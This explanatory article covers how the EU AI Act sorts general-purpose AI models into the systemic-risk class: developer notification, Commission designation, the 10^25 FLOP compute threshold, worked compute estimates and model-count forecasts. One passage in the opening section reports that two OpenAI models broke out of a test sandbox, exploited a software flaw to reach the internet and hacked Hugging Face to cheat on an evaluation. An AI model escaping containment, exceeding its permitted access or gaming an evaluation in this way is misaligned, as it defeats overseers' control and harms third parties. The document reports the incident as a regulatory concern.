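# How AI models are brought under systemic-risk rules: developer notification and regulator designation

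## What systemic-risk rules are and why AI models must be sorted

Systemic-risk rules are laws that place extra safety duties on the developers of the most capable AI models. The European Union has such rules in its AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and has taken effect in stages since. The Act places a basic set of duties on every developer of a general-purpose AI model, and a heavier set on developers of a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", or systemic-risk model for short. The Act calls the developer a "provider", meaning a company that develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the EU market, wherever the company is headquartered.

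Someone has to decide which models belong in the stricter class. The heavier duties take a good deal of staff time and computing, so applying them to every model would give a university spin-off the same obligations as OpenAI, while applying them to too few would miss the models that prompted the rules. The company that built a model is the first to have the facts needed for the decision, such as how much computing went into training and how the model did in internal tests. A regulator in Brussels learns them only if the company reports them or officials seek them out.

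### Models, systems and systemic risk

*Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different downstream products. The large language models behind chatbots are the standard example, since the same model may also power a coding tool and a customer-service line. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before release. The Commission's non-binding guidelines of July 2025 (the Guidelines) supply a numerical threshold, which the definition lacks. According to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, a model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), which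 are basic arithmetic steps.

An AI system is the product that someone builds around a model. Systems have their own, better-known scheme of four risk levels. The European Commission's *AI Act* describes them as running from banned practices such as social scoring, through "high-risk" uses such as marking exams or scoring credit, down to minimal risk. The high-risk label depends on what a system is for, while the systemic-risk label applies to a model, mainly because of what it can do. A minimal-risk product can therefore contain a systemic-risk model.

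Article 3(65) defines systemic risk in one long sentence, which comes apart into three requirements:

- The risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities". Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities at least equal to those "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models".
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
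- It can spread at scale across the value chain, that is, from the model into the products and services that other companies build on it.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives as examples incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material, offensive hacking, manipulation that harms people, threats to fundamental rights, and the loss of human control over AI. Two of these occurred together in July 2026, when two OpenAI models hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, to cheat on an evaluation. The Next Web's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the models had broken out of a secure test environment, exploited an unknown flaw in third-party software to reach the internet, and hacked into Hugging Face's production systems.

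The term "systemic risk" comes from finance, where it refers to the breakdown of a whole system, as when one bank's failure causes others to fail. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) trace the term from studies of the 1930s bank runs to the EU financial law that followed the 2008 crisis. The AI Act, by contrast, focuses on the capabilities of individual models, which the three scholars consider too narrow. They argue that models well behind the frontier can cause large-scale discrimination or produce a flood of false output, and that a small model built into critical infrastructure may matter more than a giant one that few institutions use.

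The term "systemic risk" does seem to suggest more than the definition covers. But the narrow definition is more practical for sorting models. It concerns one model from one company, so there is always someone who can be given the duties, whereas no developer could notify the Commission of an interaction among a hundred models.

### The Commission and the AI Office

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has sole authority to supervise general-purpose AI models under the Act. National authorities supervise most AI systems, but they have no equivalent power over the underlying general-purpose models. The AI Office carries out the Commission's supervisory work and is not a separate agency. Article 3(47) defines it as a function of the Commission, and any reference to the AI Office in the Act counts as a reference to the Commission. So when the AI Office examines a model and concludes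 that it belongs in the stricter class, the resulting legal decision is the Commission's.

The AI Office is small for the job. The Next Web put the unit that wields the new powers over advanced models at 36 people in late July 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the pool of outside experts able to evaluate frontier models as thin, and cites a recommendation by the organisation Pour Demain to raise the supervisory staff to at least 160 by 2030. A scientific panel of 60 independent AI experts, which first met shortly before enforcement began, helps by advising the office and can send it a formal warning about a particular model, called a qualified alert.

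### What changes when a model enters the class

The basic duties are mostly about paperwork. Every developer of a general-purpose AI model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content it used for training. The developer of a systemic-risk model must do all this and also meet four further duties, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* gives in full:

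- **Evaluation.** The developer tests the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods. These must include adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm, and the developer must document the results.
- **Risk assessment and mitigation.** The developer assesses and reduces systemic risks at EU level. This covers risks from the model's development as well as from its release and use, so the work cannot wait until launch day.
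- **Incident reporting.** The developer tracks serious incidents and reports them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible fixes. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment.
- **Cybersecurity.** The developer protects both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. Someone who steals a model's files can strip out its safeguards, which would undo much of the work under the other duties.

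These instructions are broad and leave unclear how much testing is enough. A voluntary code of practice, drafted by independent experts, provides the detail. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all developers of general-purpose models, while its safety and security chapter is only for those with systemic-risk models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code. Christoph names Meta as the most prominent company that had not signed as of May 2026. A developer that neither signs the code nor follows a harmonised European standard must show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way.

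### Two ways to sort models

The sorting can be left entirely to developers or entirely to a regulator. In the first case, each company compares its own model with the legal test and reports the result. In the second, the regulator examines models and decides which ones the rules cover.

Self-classification relies on companies to report honestly, even though doing so creates extra work for them. If a regulator decides instead, it needs enough staff and technical skill to judge models it did not build. Its decisions also depend partly on developers' honesty, because much of what a regulator knows about a model comes from its developer. Christoph makes a similar point about enforcement in general, arguing that without reliable information on what models can do and how companies trained them, the AI Office cannot tell whether anyone is complying.

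The AI Act combines the two. The European Commission's *Article 51* contains the test for membership of the class, and the European Commission's *Article 52* the procedure. Between them they open these routes:

- **Notification by the developer.** A developer whose model has high-impact capabilities must tell the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most. The clock starts when the model meets the test or when it becomes known that it will. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Along with the notification, the developer may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk.
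- **Designation of a model that nobody notified.** If the Commission becomes aware of a model that presents systemic risks and whose developer has kept quiet, it may place the model in the class by its own decision.
- **Designation on the Commission's own initiative under Annex XIII.** This annex lists criteria such as a model's capabilities and its number of users. It lets the Commission reach models whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced ones, whether or not they cross the compute line.
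- **Designation after a qualified alert.** The same criteria apply, but a warning from the scientific panel sets the process going.

Under the ordinary process, the developer must notify the Commission of a model that meets the test for systemic risk. If the developer fails to do so, or if the test misses a model, the Commission can designate the model itself. The Commission must also ensure that a list of systemic-risk models is published and kept up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

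### How the two tiers came about

None of this was in the Commission's original proposal of April 2021, which regulated AI according to its use and had no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 exposed this gap, since a model that serves many purposes has no single use to regulate. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed binding duties for the developers of all "foundation models", as general-purpose models were then often called. That autumn Spain, which was chairing the talks among the member states, proposed a tiered scheme with heavier duties for only the most powerful models. In November France, Germany and Italy opposed any binding rules on the models themselves and proposed codes of conduct instead.

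Negotiators settled the matter in the political agreement of 8 December 2023. All developers of general-purpose models would have light duties, and models with systemic risk would fall under a stricter tier. The code of practice seems to derive from what the three governments had asked for, except that binding duties now back it. The compromise also meant that models had to be sorted. Parliament's version needed only a definition of a foundation model, but two tiers require a criterion for separating them and someone to apply it.

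### When the rules apply

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties of model developers begin to apply, along with the rules on notification and designation |
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gains its enforcement powers over model developers, including the power to fine |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025 |

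The duties did not apply to every model at once. Older models got extra time so that suppliers could adapt them, according to Stieffatre's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*. Developers of newer models had duties for a year before the Commission could enforce them. During that year, the AI Office received information from developers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them about their risk management, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Office still prefers these talks to using its formal powers.

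The AI Office soon used its formal powers, sending its first official requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their Article 55 duties.

Because the dates were staggered, the routes into the class opened at different times. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* shows that the chapter containing Articles 51 and 52 has applied since August 2025, so the Commission could in principle have designated a model from then on. Article 90, on qualified alerts, belongs to the enforcement chapter, so that route opened a year later than the others.

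The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is the first set of amendments to the Act. The two institutions adopted it on 8 July 2026, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the enforcement powers did. Its best-known change postpones the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 because the technical standards were late.

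The Omnibus did not change Article 51 or 52. None of its 43 points on the AI Act amends either article, and the Commission's consolidated text, which marks every change the Omnibus made, shows none there. Article 55, Annex XIII, the definitions of systemic risk and high-impact capabilities, and the August 2025 start date for the model duties are also unchanged. In the chapter on general-purpose models, only Article 56(6) changed. The Commission can no longer approve a code of practice through a formal implementing act, and instead publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate.

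The Omnibus does affect the AI Office, which runs the procedure. It makes the office the sole supervisor of many AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model, and of systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. While the text was still being negotiated, Christoph warned that such tasks would worsen the office's staff shortage. Under the final law, the office "shall be allocated adequate resources", but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so its funding still depends on the EU's ordinary budget negotiations.

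## The legal test and the training-compute threshold

Under Article 51, a general-purpose AI model is classed as having systemic risk if it meets either of two conditions. Condition (a) is that the model has high-impact capabilities, judged with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". Condition (b) is that the European Commission decides, taking into account the criteria in Annex XIII, that the model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those in condition (a). A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to meet condition (a).

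According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model enters the class as soon as it meets condition (a), and its developer owes the heavier duties even if it never notified anyone. Condition (b) has no effect until the Commission takes a decision and informs the developer.

Condition (b) is also broader, because a model can qualify through its impact as well as its capabilities. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes applying this condition to ESM3, a biology model trained with about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. The paper argues that the Commission could designate ESM3 because the model could help people with certain steps toward a biological threat.

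In practice, condition (a) is hard to use without the presumption. The Commission is supposed to specify the tools and methodologies in further legislation, but so far compute is the only measure with a numerical threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP and it matches the best models in the world. The model meets condition (a), so the duties apply. But the Guidelines tie notification to requirements that trigger the presumption, and the only such requirement is crossing the compute threshold, apart from a special rule for companies that modify other developers' models. The Commission would probably learn of such a model only if officials or outside scientists noticed it.

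### A moving standard and a fixed number

The test for high-impact capabilities compares a model with the most advanced models, which keep getting better. The Commission therefore expects the required level to change over time and "does not consider it to refer to a fixed level of capabilities" (Guidelines, paragraph 38). When a developer contests the presumption, its model is compared with the most advanced models at the time of notification.

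The threshold, however, has stayed at the 10^25 FLOP that legislators set. It was a reasonable description of the frontier when they were drafting the Act. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 4.6 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. These are about twice and 46 times the threshold. A new model that only just crosses 10^25 is therefore legally presumed to match the most advanced models, though it very likely doesn't.

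The Commission gives the presumption less weight near the threshold. If a developer disputes the presumption, the Commission will consider how far the model's training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, along with benchmark scores and other evidence of what the model can do. This helps a developer with a modest model, but the developer must still notify the Commission, and the AI Office must still read the file.

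### Whether high-impact capabilities are enough

Condition (a) mentions only capabilities. Hacker and colleagues argue that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient, and that a model must also present systemic risk to fall in the class. They read the articles together and in light of their purpose, noting that the Act's definition of systemic risk also requires market impact and spread across the value chain. They concede that the words "any of the following" in Article 51(1) suggest at first glance that capabilities alone are enough.

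Article 52(2) gives some support to the view that capabilities alone don't settle a model's classification. It lets a developer argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold. If capabilities alone were decisive, the developer could argue only about capabilities. But "exceptionally" suggests that capabilities are normally enough. The Commission leans this way in the Guidelines, writing that high-impact capabilities "determine" a model's classification, while allowing that a highly capable model might in rare cases present no systemic risk.

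The disagreement is largely about who has to prove what. The Commission reads the law as requiring the developer to show that the risk is absent. If the scholars are right, the Commission would presumably have to show that the risk is present, at least when it classifies a model as posing systemic risk against the developer's will. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point with authority.

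### Estimating training compute

The Guidelines describe two ways to estimate training compute and let developers choose any method, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%.

The hardware-based method starts from the chips:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the time they ran, in seconds, H each chip's peak number of operations per second, and U the share of that peak the chips achieved.

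The architecture-based method starts from the model. For a standard large language model, it comes to:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of training tokens, the word fragments it learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, as Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) explain in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. Running a token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and working backwards to see how each parameter should change takes about four more. For a "mixture-of-experts" model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, the study counts only the active ones.

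Two of Meta's models fall on either side of the threshold. Llama 3.1 70B has 70 billion parameters and its larger sibling has 405 billion, and Meta trained both on about 15 trillion tokens:

- **Llama 3.1 70B:** 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 63% of the threshold.
- **Llama 3.1 405B:** 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than three times the threshold.

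Erben and colleagues use a slightly higher token count and get 3.8 × 10^25 for the larger model. A detailed calculation that allows for the length of the training texts gives 4.06 × 10^25. The two figures differ by about 6%, and the legal result is the same.

The smaller model is below the threshold as much because of the number of tokens Meta trained it on as because of its size. It would have crossed the threshold with about 24 trillion tokens, fewer than the 36 trillion used to train two of the small models that the Guidelines give as worked examples.

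The hardware method shows how quickly a large cluster can reach the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Meta used 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips for the 405B model. Each chip peaks at about 989 trillion operations per second, and Erben and colleagues report that language-model training typically achieves 20% to 60% of that peak. At an assumed 40%, the cluster performs about 6.5 × 10^18 operations per second. It passes the threshold after about 18 days and reaches 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP after about 68 days.

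The margin of error matters for models close to the threshold. If a developer estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the true figure is 30% higher, training used 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold. Estimates by the two methods can also differ by up to a factor of two when someone has to guess at missing information. This is one reason Erben and colleagues would require developers to report both estimates.

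### What goes into the total

The formulas are simple, but someone first has to decide which computing belongs in them. The Act refers to the "cumulative" amount of computation, and its recital 111 includes activities meant to improve the model before release, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. As a general rule, the Commission wants developers to include all computing that contributes to the model's capabilities. The annex to the Guidelines gives examples:

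| Counts | Need not count |
|---|---|
| Any computing that directly updates the model's parameters | Evaluations and red-teaming that only diagnose the model |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not public, including data the developer throws away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one or uses as its starting point | Training a larger "parent" model for the new model to imitate |
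| | Training auxiliary models, such as reward models that score the main model's answers |
| | Experiments that help only through what the staff learn from them |

Synthetic data is text, code or other material that an AI model produces for use in training. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100, because it needed them all to find the 10. Public synthetic data is exempt because a developer may be unable to tell it apart from other material on the internet.

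The Commission departed from parts of the scheme proposed by its outside experts, Erben and colleagues. The experts preferred to count only computing that directly affects the parameters, which would exclude synthetic data generation, though they noted that recital 111 supports including it. They also disagreed with the Commission about merged models. If a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, the Commission's approach gives a total of 10^26. The experts would have used the largest single figure, 10^25, which does not exceed the threshold, although they acknowledged that developers could use this rule to hide computing.

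### How many models are above the threshold

Epoch AI has identified 33 models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, in a list that runs to mid-2025. It could not rule out that another 22 also reached that threshold. It searched the releases of the leading laboratories, the top of the benchmark rankings and the most-downloaded models on the sharing site Hugging Face.

These figures are less certain than they look because most developers keep their training compute secret. Epoch AI rates only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision. For many others, it inferred compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average in its tests on models with known compute. It calls ten entries speculative, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Outsiders can estimate roughly how many models exceed the threshold, but they often can't tell whether a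 particular model near it does.

For later dates there are forecasts. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected how much computing the world would devote to AI, growing by a median of 4.1 times a year. They assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after. Then they divided that among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the largest took up around 90%. Running this a thousand times gave a range of outcomes:

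| Models released by the end of | Above 10^25 FLOP: median (90% interval) | Above 10^26 FLOP: median (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

On past data, the method estimated 23 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024, close to the 24 in Epoch AI's database, and its intervals contained every observed count from 2020 to 2023. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a different method and reached a similar estimate of about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its conservative scenario and about 80 in its aggressive one.

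On these numbers, roughly 77 models should be above the EU's threshold by the end of 2026, but the number with legal duties will be different. Some of the 77 are on sale only outside the EU, and others came out before August 2025 and still have extra time to comply. On the other hand, Kumar and Manning left out modified versions, and a company that substantially modifies someone else's model can acquire duties of its own. Leaving out the original developer's versions affects the count less, because the Guidelines treat everything a developer builds from one large pre-training run as the same model.

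Even with generous allowances, this is a lot of models for a unit of 36 people, and each year adds more than the last.

### The case for compute as a first filter

The best-known defence of compute thresholds, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), predates the EU's enforcement. It argued that compute was the most suitable metric for identifying models that deserve closer scrutiny, because compute correlates with capabilities and risks, can be calculated, is available to regulators early, and can be checked by outsiders. The paper treats high compute only as a reason to examine a model, and the examination then shows whether the model is dangerous.

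The evidence for the correlation is good at the level of whole models. Erben and colleagues, who include Heim, point to data on 231 language models in which those trained with more compute predicted text better. They also note that training costs rise with compute. Around 10^25 FLOP corresponded to about $7 million in training costs, so most small developers fall below the threshold.

Benchmarks, an alternative to compute thresholds, measure capability directly, but their results depend on how testers phrase the questions, and most cover a narrow field. A low score may mean only that the testers failed to bring out an ability the model has. A developer also can't run a benchmark until the model exists, but it knows its compute budget before training begins. This seems to me the strongest argument for using compute in a law meant to provide advance warning.

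### Objections to compute

*The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper by the AI developer Cohere, argues that compute is not the same as capability or risk. Three developments make compute a weaker indicator of both.

Algorithms keep getting more efficient, so developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability. Models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can now do things that once required well over that amount. These gains would justify lowering the threshold if the Act targeted a fixed level of danger. But it targets the most advanced models, whose developers have mostly used the gains to make still better models. A threshold meant to pick out the frontier should therefore rise with it. Erben and colleagues reach the same conclusion and recommend 10^26 FLOP, aiming to catch the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

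Distillation is a harder problem for the threshold. A developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a large parent, and the student gains much of the parent's ability with relatively little compute. Under the Guidelines, the parent's training doesn't count towards the student's total. For example, Llama 3.1 405B might write one trillion tokens of unpublished text for a 70B student trained on 15 trillion tokens in all. Writing the text would take about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, at two operations per parameter per token. Adding the student's own training would bring the total to about 7.1 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. Including the parent's training would bring it to about 4.3 × 10^25.

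The exclusion exists because a company that distils another firm's model may not know how much compute went into that model. As a result, a strong student model can fall outside the presumption.

Developers can also improve a model's answers by using more compute when the model runs, for example by having it reason at length or make several attempts and pick the best. This does not count as training compute. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI's small reasoning models o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini were probably below 10^25 FLOP. It gave up estimating the compute of larger reasoning models from their scores because the usual relationship between scores and compute may not hold. Erben and colleagues think a threshold for developers should not count compute used by downstream users, but should count the same techniques when a developer uses them during training.

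Their main reply to all these objections is that the threshold doesn't have to catch every dangerous model, because condition (b) lets the Commission designate the ones it misses. This is legally correct, but in practice it depends on the Commission finding those models and having the staff to build a case. The threshold was attractive in the first place because it required so little searching and so few staff.

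The study also says that developers could make the threshold ineffective if they stopped training larger base models and relied on improvements to existing ones that take little compute. Its authors saw no sign of this in 2025, but they noted that DeepSeek had used about 20% of R1's compute after pre-training, a shift they said they would probably not have foreseen a year earlier.

### Whether the Commission has changed the threshold

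Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds and to supplement the benchmarks and indicators when necessary to reflect the state of the art. A delegated act lets the Commission change or add to non-essential parts of a law without a full legislative procedure. In its own guidance, the Commission says that it "must adjust this threshold when necessary", so adjustment is a duty, though the Commission judges when it is needed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the Act contains no formula for automatic adjustment.

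Raising the threshold to 10^26 would be the simplest change. By Kumar and Manning's median forecasts, it would free about fifty models from the presumption at the end of 2026. But the threshold would need raising again, since they expect 81 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028. A threshold tied to the largest training run so far would remain suitable for longer. If it covered new models within a factor of ten of that run, Kumar and Manning forecast that it would capture a median of 14 to 16 models a year through 2028. But a developer planning a model couldn't be sure whether a rival's larger one would move the threshold first. Erben and colleagues add that leading laboratories might time their disclosures to influence the threshold, and they prefer reviews twice a year.

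An internal Commission note from February 2026, seen by the news service MLex, listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and work on the criteria for systemic risk among the items to set aside, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold and that it had not committed to doing so.

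No delegated act had changed the threshold when enforcement began. The European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets it at 10^25 FLOP and includes no benchmarks, and there is no public sign of a change since.

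## How developers notify the Commission of their own models

A developer whose model will cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold must notify the European Commission, and the deadline often falls before training begins. Under Article 52(1), in the Commission's consolidated text, the two-week limit starts when "it becomes known" that the model will meet the threshold. Developers of large models usually know this well in advance, because they have to plan the training and reserve computing for it.

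### The steps

The European Commission sets out the sequence in the Guidelines:

1. Before the large pre-training run starts, the developer estimates all the compute that will count towards the model, including later fine-tuning.
2. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the developer notifies the Commission within two weeks.
3. If the estimate is lower, the developer keeps track of actual and expected compute during training and for the rest of the model's life. It notifies the Commission if the total crosses the threshold or is going to.

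In the notification, the developer gives the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explains how it arrived at the number, including any approximations. A developer that thinks its model poses no systemic risk may attach its arguments. The AI Office has a dedicated email address for notifications and offers practical guidance on them, according to Sorbonne University's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a repost of the Commission's announcement.

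Article 52(1) does not require a developer to wait for the Commission's answer before it continues training or releases the model, as long as it meets the duties for models with systemic risk. A developer that fails to notify risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can still designate the model.

The Commission has to trust much of what developers tell it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that no existing threshold regime has an independent technical way to verify the compute they report.

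The rule is unclear for estimates just below the threshold. The Commission wants a notification if the developer can "reasonably foresee" that crossing the threshold is "reasonably likely", without giving a percentage. A developer with an estimate of 9 × 10^24 FLOP and the permitted 30% margin of error could defend either notifying or not notifying. Notifying is safer, because the Act has a fine for failing to notify but not for notifying unnecessarily.

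The duty to notify can fall on a company that had no part in training the model. If a developer outside the EU clearly rules out any use of its model there, and another firm builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU anyway, the Commission treats that firm as the model's developer. The firm would then have to report the model's training compute.

### A run that crosses the threshold midway

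Suppose a developer rents 8,192 of Nvidia's H100 chips and expects to run them at 40% of their peak speed. They perform about 2.8 × 10^23 operations a day and reach 10^25 after almost 36 days. The developer plans a 60-day run, with little training afterwards:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 January 2027 | Management approves the run. The estimate is 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, so the two weeks begin |
| 25 January | Last day to notify |
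| 1 February | Training starts |
| 8 March | The total passes 10^25 FLOP |
| 1 April | Training ends |

The deadline here does not depend on the day the model crosses the threshold. A developer that waited until 8 March and then took its two weeks would notify on 22 March, eight weeks late.

If the developer had instead planned a run of only 30 days, the estimate would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP and the developer would have nothing to report in January. Suppose that on 15 February the results look good and management extends the run to 45 days, which raises the estimate to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer now knows that the model will cross the threshold, and it has until 1 March to notify the Commission, a week before the crossing.

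The duty to notify can also arise after release. If the developer keeps to 30 days, releases the model in April and decides on 1 September to add 2 × 10^24 FLOP of further training, the total will be 1.04 × 10^25, just above the 10^25 threshold, and the deadline is 15 September. The Commission asks developers to monitor compute throughout the model's life, including its time on the market, though a developer might object that recital 111 mentions only activities "prior to deployment".

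### Very capable models below the threshold

Article 52(1) ties the duty to notify to high-impact capabilities and doesn't mention compute. Taken literally, it also covers the developer of a model that matches the world's best models but stays below the compute threshold.

The Guidelines, by contrast, tie notification to the compute threshold, apart from the rule for modified models. Footnotes 6 and 7 limit this narrower reading to the period before a delegated act sets new thresholds or benchmarks. In its answers to common questions, the European Commission goes further and says that developers of models below 10^25 FLOP are "not expected to notify" it or to comply with the safety and security duties, unless it designates the model.

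This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the Guidelines, where the Commission writes that a developer has the heavier duties as soon as its model has high-impact capabilities. The Commission has also told developers to notify it "when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models", which sounds like a test of capability, though that wording may just be a loose summary for the public.

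The narrow reading has a basis in the Act. Recital 112, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, ties notification to "the requirements that lead to the presumption", and the presumption in Article 51 is based on compute. The narrow reading is also practical, because a two-week deadline needs a starting date and a developer can rarely name the day its model matched the most advanced ones. It would be harsh to fine a company for missing a deadline when it couldn't have known the starting date.

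However, a recital can help interpret an article but can't override it, and the article refers to the capability condition without limiting it to compute. The Guidelines also do not bind the EU's Court of Justice. If the Court preferred the literal reading, some developers that had not notified the Commission would have broken the law, though they could cite the Commission's advice in any dispute over a fine.

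For now, the Commission does not expect developers to notify it of very capable models below the threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways to build such a model that the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller pre-trained model, reusing components of existing models, enlarging an already trained model, and running a model with unusually large amounts of compute. The Commission would have to find such a model itself, and a designation under Annex XIII would not apply retroactively.

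Adding a benchmark score to the presumption by delegated act would narrow the gap, because a developer can tell when its model reaches a given score.

### Which versions count as one model

The Commission defines a model broadly so that developers, who release new versions often, don't have to notify it of each one. A model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, the main run that builds its general abilities from a large amount of data. Earlier experimental runs don't count. Anything the same developer does to the model afterwards is part of the same lifecycle, even if it sells the result under a new name, so one notification can cover a whole family of products.

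The European Commission says it chose this rule for legal certainty, because it is hard at present to say which changes are large enough to make a new model. The difficulty extends beyond the EU. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), Sun, Parker and colleagues reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found that definitions of an AI model were sparse and often depended on definitions of an AI system. They propose defining today's models by their architecture and trained parameters. Under that definition, adding a separate content filter does not change the model but ordinary fine-tuning does, though someone would still have to decide how much fine-tuning makes a different model.

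The broad rule matters more as developers shift compute from pre-training to later stages. A developer could notify the Commission of a model at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, then use another 2 × 10^25 FLOP for further training without having to notify it again under Article 52(1). The developer would still have to assess the model's risks continuously, so the AI Office might learn of the change in other ways.

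The rule also makes it hard for outsiders to check who should have notified. The Commission acknowledges that telling whether a release is a new model may require non-public details of its training. Even basic facts about availability can be hard to get. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), citing the news site heise, reports that in September 2026 the Commission would not comment on which model versions were available in the EU.

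### Companies that modify another developer's model

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the developer of a new one only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's rule of thumb is that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that a model modified this much also has high-impact capabilities. The company must then notify the Commission and take on the heavier duties for systemic-risk models. The Commission reasons that the original developer could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would change the risks.

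Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so a modifier would need to use about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP to reach a third of that, which is more than the threshold for a model trained from scratch. The Commission accepts that few modifications may qualify at present and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

The threshold is much lower if the modifier doesn't know how much compute the original model used and can't estimate it. The Commission then uses a third of the legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. For a model of that scale, a modifier that knew the figure could use up to 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP before having to notify, 46 times as much as one that neither knew nor could estimate it. A developer that keeps its compute secret can therefore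 bring customers who modify its model under the rules.

The one-third rule can also leave nobody responsible for notifying. If the original model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and a modifier adds 2.5 × 10^24, the total is 1.05 × 10^25, just above the threshold. But the modifier used only 31% of the original's compute, so by the rule of thumb it isn't the developer of the resulting model, and the original developer didn't do the extra training. This can happen only when the original took between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. Even then, the Commission could still find the modification significant for some other reason.

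Many companies fine-tune models through the original developer's online service and never hold the model's files. The Commission decides case by case who has modified the model and suggests that control over its parameters may be an important factor. In these arrangements, that would often be a reason to treat the original developer as the one who modified the model.

### Models on the market before August 2025

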